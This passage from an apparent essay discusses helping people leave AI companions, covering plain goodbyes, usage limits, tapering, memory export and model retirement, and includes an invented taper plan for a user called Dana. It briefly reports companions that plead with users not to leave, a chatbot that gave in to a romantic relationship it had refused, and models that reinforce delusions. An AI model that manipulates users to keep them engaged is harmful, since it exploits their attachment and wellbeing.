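Leaving an AI companion by choice may be easier than losing one. Poonsiriwong and colleagues read about 800 posts from Reddit forums about chatbots and AI companions. Users who had ended the relationship themselves more often wrote about it as over. Those who thought a company's change could be reversed often kept trying to repair their companion. One user repeatedly loaded old conversations into a chatbot, knowing that the result would "glitch, and die again".

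This comparison doesn't show that having a choice brings closure, because people who choose to leave may already be ready to leave. Choosing to leave also doesn't always bring closure. One married man uninstalled an app because it was taking him away from his family, and then felt "empty". Most of the people in Chen and Hiniker's study who broke up with their companions went back to them.

### What an off-ramp could include

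The most direct evidence is for companions **accepting a goodbye at once**. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who received a plain goodbye left after an average of 16 seconds. A companion could reply in one line, ask no question and send no notification that evening. The experiment shows that a plain goodbye lets people leave, but not that it improves their lives.

**A usage summary** might show someone that they spent six hours with a companion last week, mostly after eleven at night. Phones already report screen time, but for companions this is a proposal. The summary would be more useful next to a target the user had set, because a total alone doesn't show whether the time was well spent.

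**Agreed limits** have worked for social media. In a trial reported by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in 2022, letting people set daily limits on their phones reduced their use of social media and similar apps by about 16%. Limits are harder to keep with a companion because it can generate messages pleading for an exception, so the limit should be in the app's settings, where the chat can't change it. One participant in Chen and Hiniker's study, who put her phone in a drawer to stop herself texting, said she would have liked help managing her use.

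**Gradual reduction** borrows from therapy, where therapist and client usually agree on an ending, review what has changed and may space out the last sessions. A therapist should want the client to manage alone, but an AI company may lose a subscriber when a user leaves. Tapering also isn't always better than stopping abruptly. In a 2016 trial by Lindson-Hawley and colleagues, 49% of smokers who quit abruptly were abstinent after four weeks, compared with 39% of those who cut down first. This result may not apply to chatbots, but it is a good reason to compare both methods before recommending one. For people who mainly use AI for tasks, stopping abruptly seems safe, since Zhao and colleagues' participants were still slightly less lonely two weeks after their break ended.

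Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose **exporting memories** so that people can keep a record of the relationship. The record could comfort someone who wants to remember, but it could also supply material for repeated attempts to rebuild the companion. A readable album of chosen conversations might carry less of that risk than a file made for loading into another chatbot, though users still have a fair claim to everything they wrote.

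Companies already give users **notice before withdrawal**, but its effect on grief is unclear. Posting about GPT-4o peaked around its final retirement despite two weeks' notice, although the number of posts also reflects how well people had organised. Companies can offer more time. OpenAI lets organisations keep selected older models for a limited transition period, according to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*. Individuals who had moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 lost that model too on 11 March, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also propose a "sunset mode", in which the companion talks about the coming change. This would need careful limits, because users could find a plea in the companion's final messages harder to resist than any earlier one.

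**Introducing the user to people or services** is also mostly untested. Poonsiriwong and colleagues designed screens that suggest contacting a friend and help the user write the message, but haven't evaluated them. Some evidence supports helping the user prepare, because people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with an AI were more likely to have it. A referral to a doctor or support group could also help, if a place is available.

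### A four-week taper for Dana

By autumn, Dana talks to her assistant for an hour every evening, mostly about her colleagues. She wants to stop confiding in it, but deleting it would be impractical because she still needs it for letters and spreadsheets. The plan below is invented and untested as a whole, and its numbers are guesses.

| Week | Evening conversations | What Dana does | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
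| 1 | 7 of 60 minutes (420 in all) | Keeps her usual habit, reads a usage summary and books a doctor's appointment about her sleep and her fears about work. The assistant accepts each goodnight in one line. | The plain goodbye has been tested; using a summary to prepare for a taper is untested |
| 2 | 5 of 45 minutes (225) | Sets a limit in the settings that she can change only from the next day. Rings her sister on one free evening and meets a former colleague on the other. | Limits come from social media research; filling the gap this way is untested |
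| 3 | 3 of 30 minutes (90) | Takes questions about colleagues to a person first. Writes down what the conversations gave her and where else she might find it. | The review comes from therapy; its use here is untested |
| 4 | 1 of 20 minutes | Saves a few passages, deletes the assistant's memories about her colleagues and says goodbye to the evening chats. Arranges to see her sister two weeks later. | Untested, including whether deleting memories helps |

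Dana should be able to pause the plan without losing her progress or having to explain herself to the assistant. If she stops sleeping, becomes more convinced that her colleagues are plotting against her or thinks about harming herself, she needs prompt help from a person, and the timetable no longer matters. Researchers could run a trial comparing this taper with stopping the evening chats at once and with making no change. Three months later, they could ask all participants about their mood, their contact with other people and whether they had resumed the chats.

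### When there is nobody else

Dana has a sister to ring, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that designing for a transition "assumes destinations that may not exist for all users". Some people on the forums had discussed their gender or sexuality only with a companion, because they felt unsafe telling anyone they knew. One user realised through such conversations that she was transgender, came out and then chose to leave the companion. If the company had ended the relationship earlier, she might have lost her only support.

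This is a strong argument against forcing a healthy adult to taper, but a weaker one against withdrawing a model that reinforces delusions. A company can remove dangerous behaviour quickly while keeping the companion's name, memories and manner as far as possible. If it is withdrawing a model only to save money, it can give months of notice. In either case it should offer isolated users contact with a person, since a list of links may be little use to someone who has just lost the only companion they talked to.

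### When an AI coaches the separation

One Reddit user who left an AI companion worked with a separate AI assistant to draw up "hard rules" against going back, sending one last message or looking for a replacement character. The user kept to the rules, but said that not staying "alone in my own head with it" mattered most.

The method may have worked, but it also put one AI in charge of ending the user's relationship with another. Some of Poonsiriwong and colleagues' designs go further by having the companion itself suggest that the user has grown enough to leave. The companion would then judge the user's readiness as well as provide the comfort. Users may also wear down an AI that sets boundaries. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study spent several days declaring her love to a chatbot that told her to love someone in the real world. The refusals hurt her, and the chatbot eventually agreed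 to the relationship.

An assistant can help with less authority than this. It can record a goal in the user's own words, show it when asked and let the user decide whether to change it. It shouldn't praise the user for keeping to the goal or express disappointment at a lapse, because either would give the user a new reason to seek its approval. A sister or a doctor is better placed to ask how things are going. If Dana wants to resume her evening chats in the fifth week, she should be able to decide that without asking the assistant.
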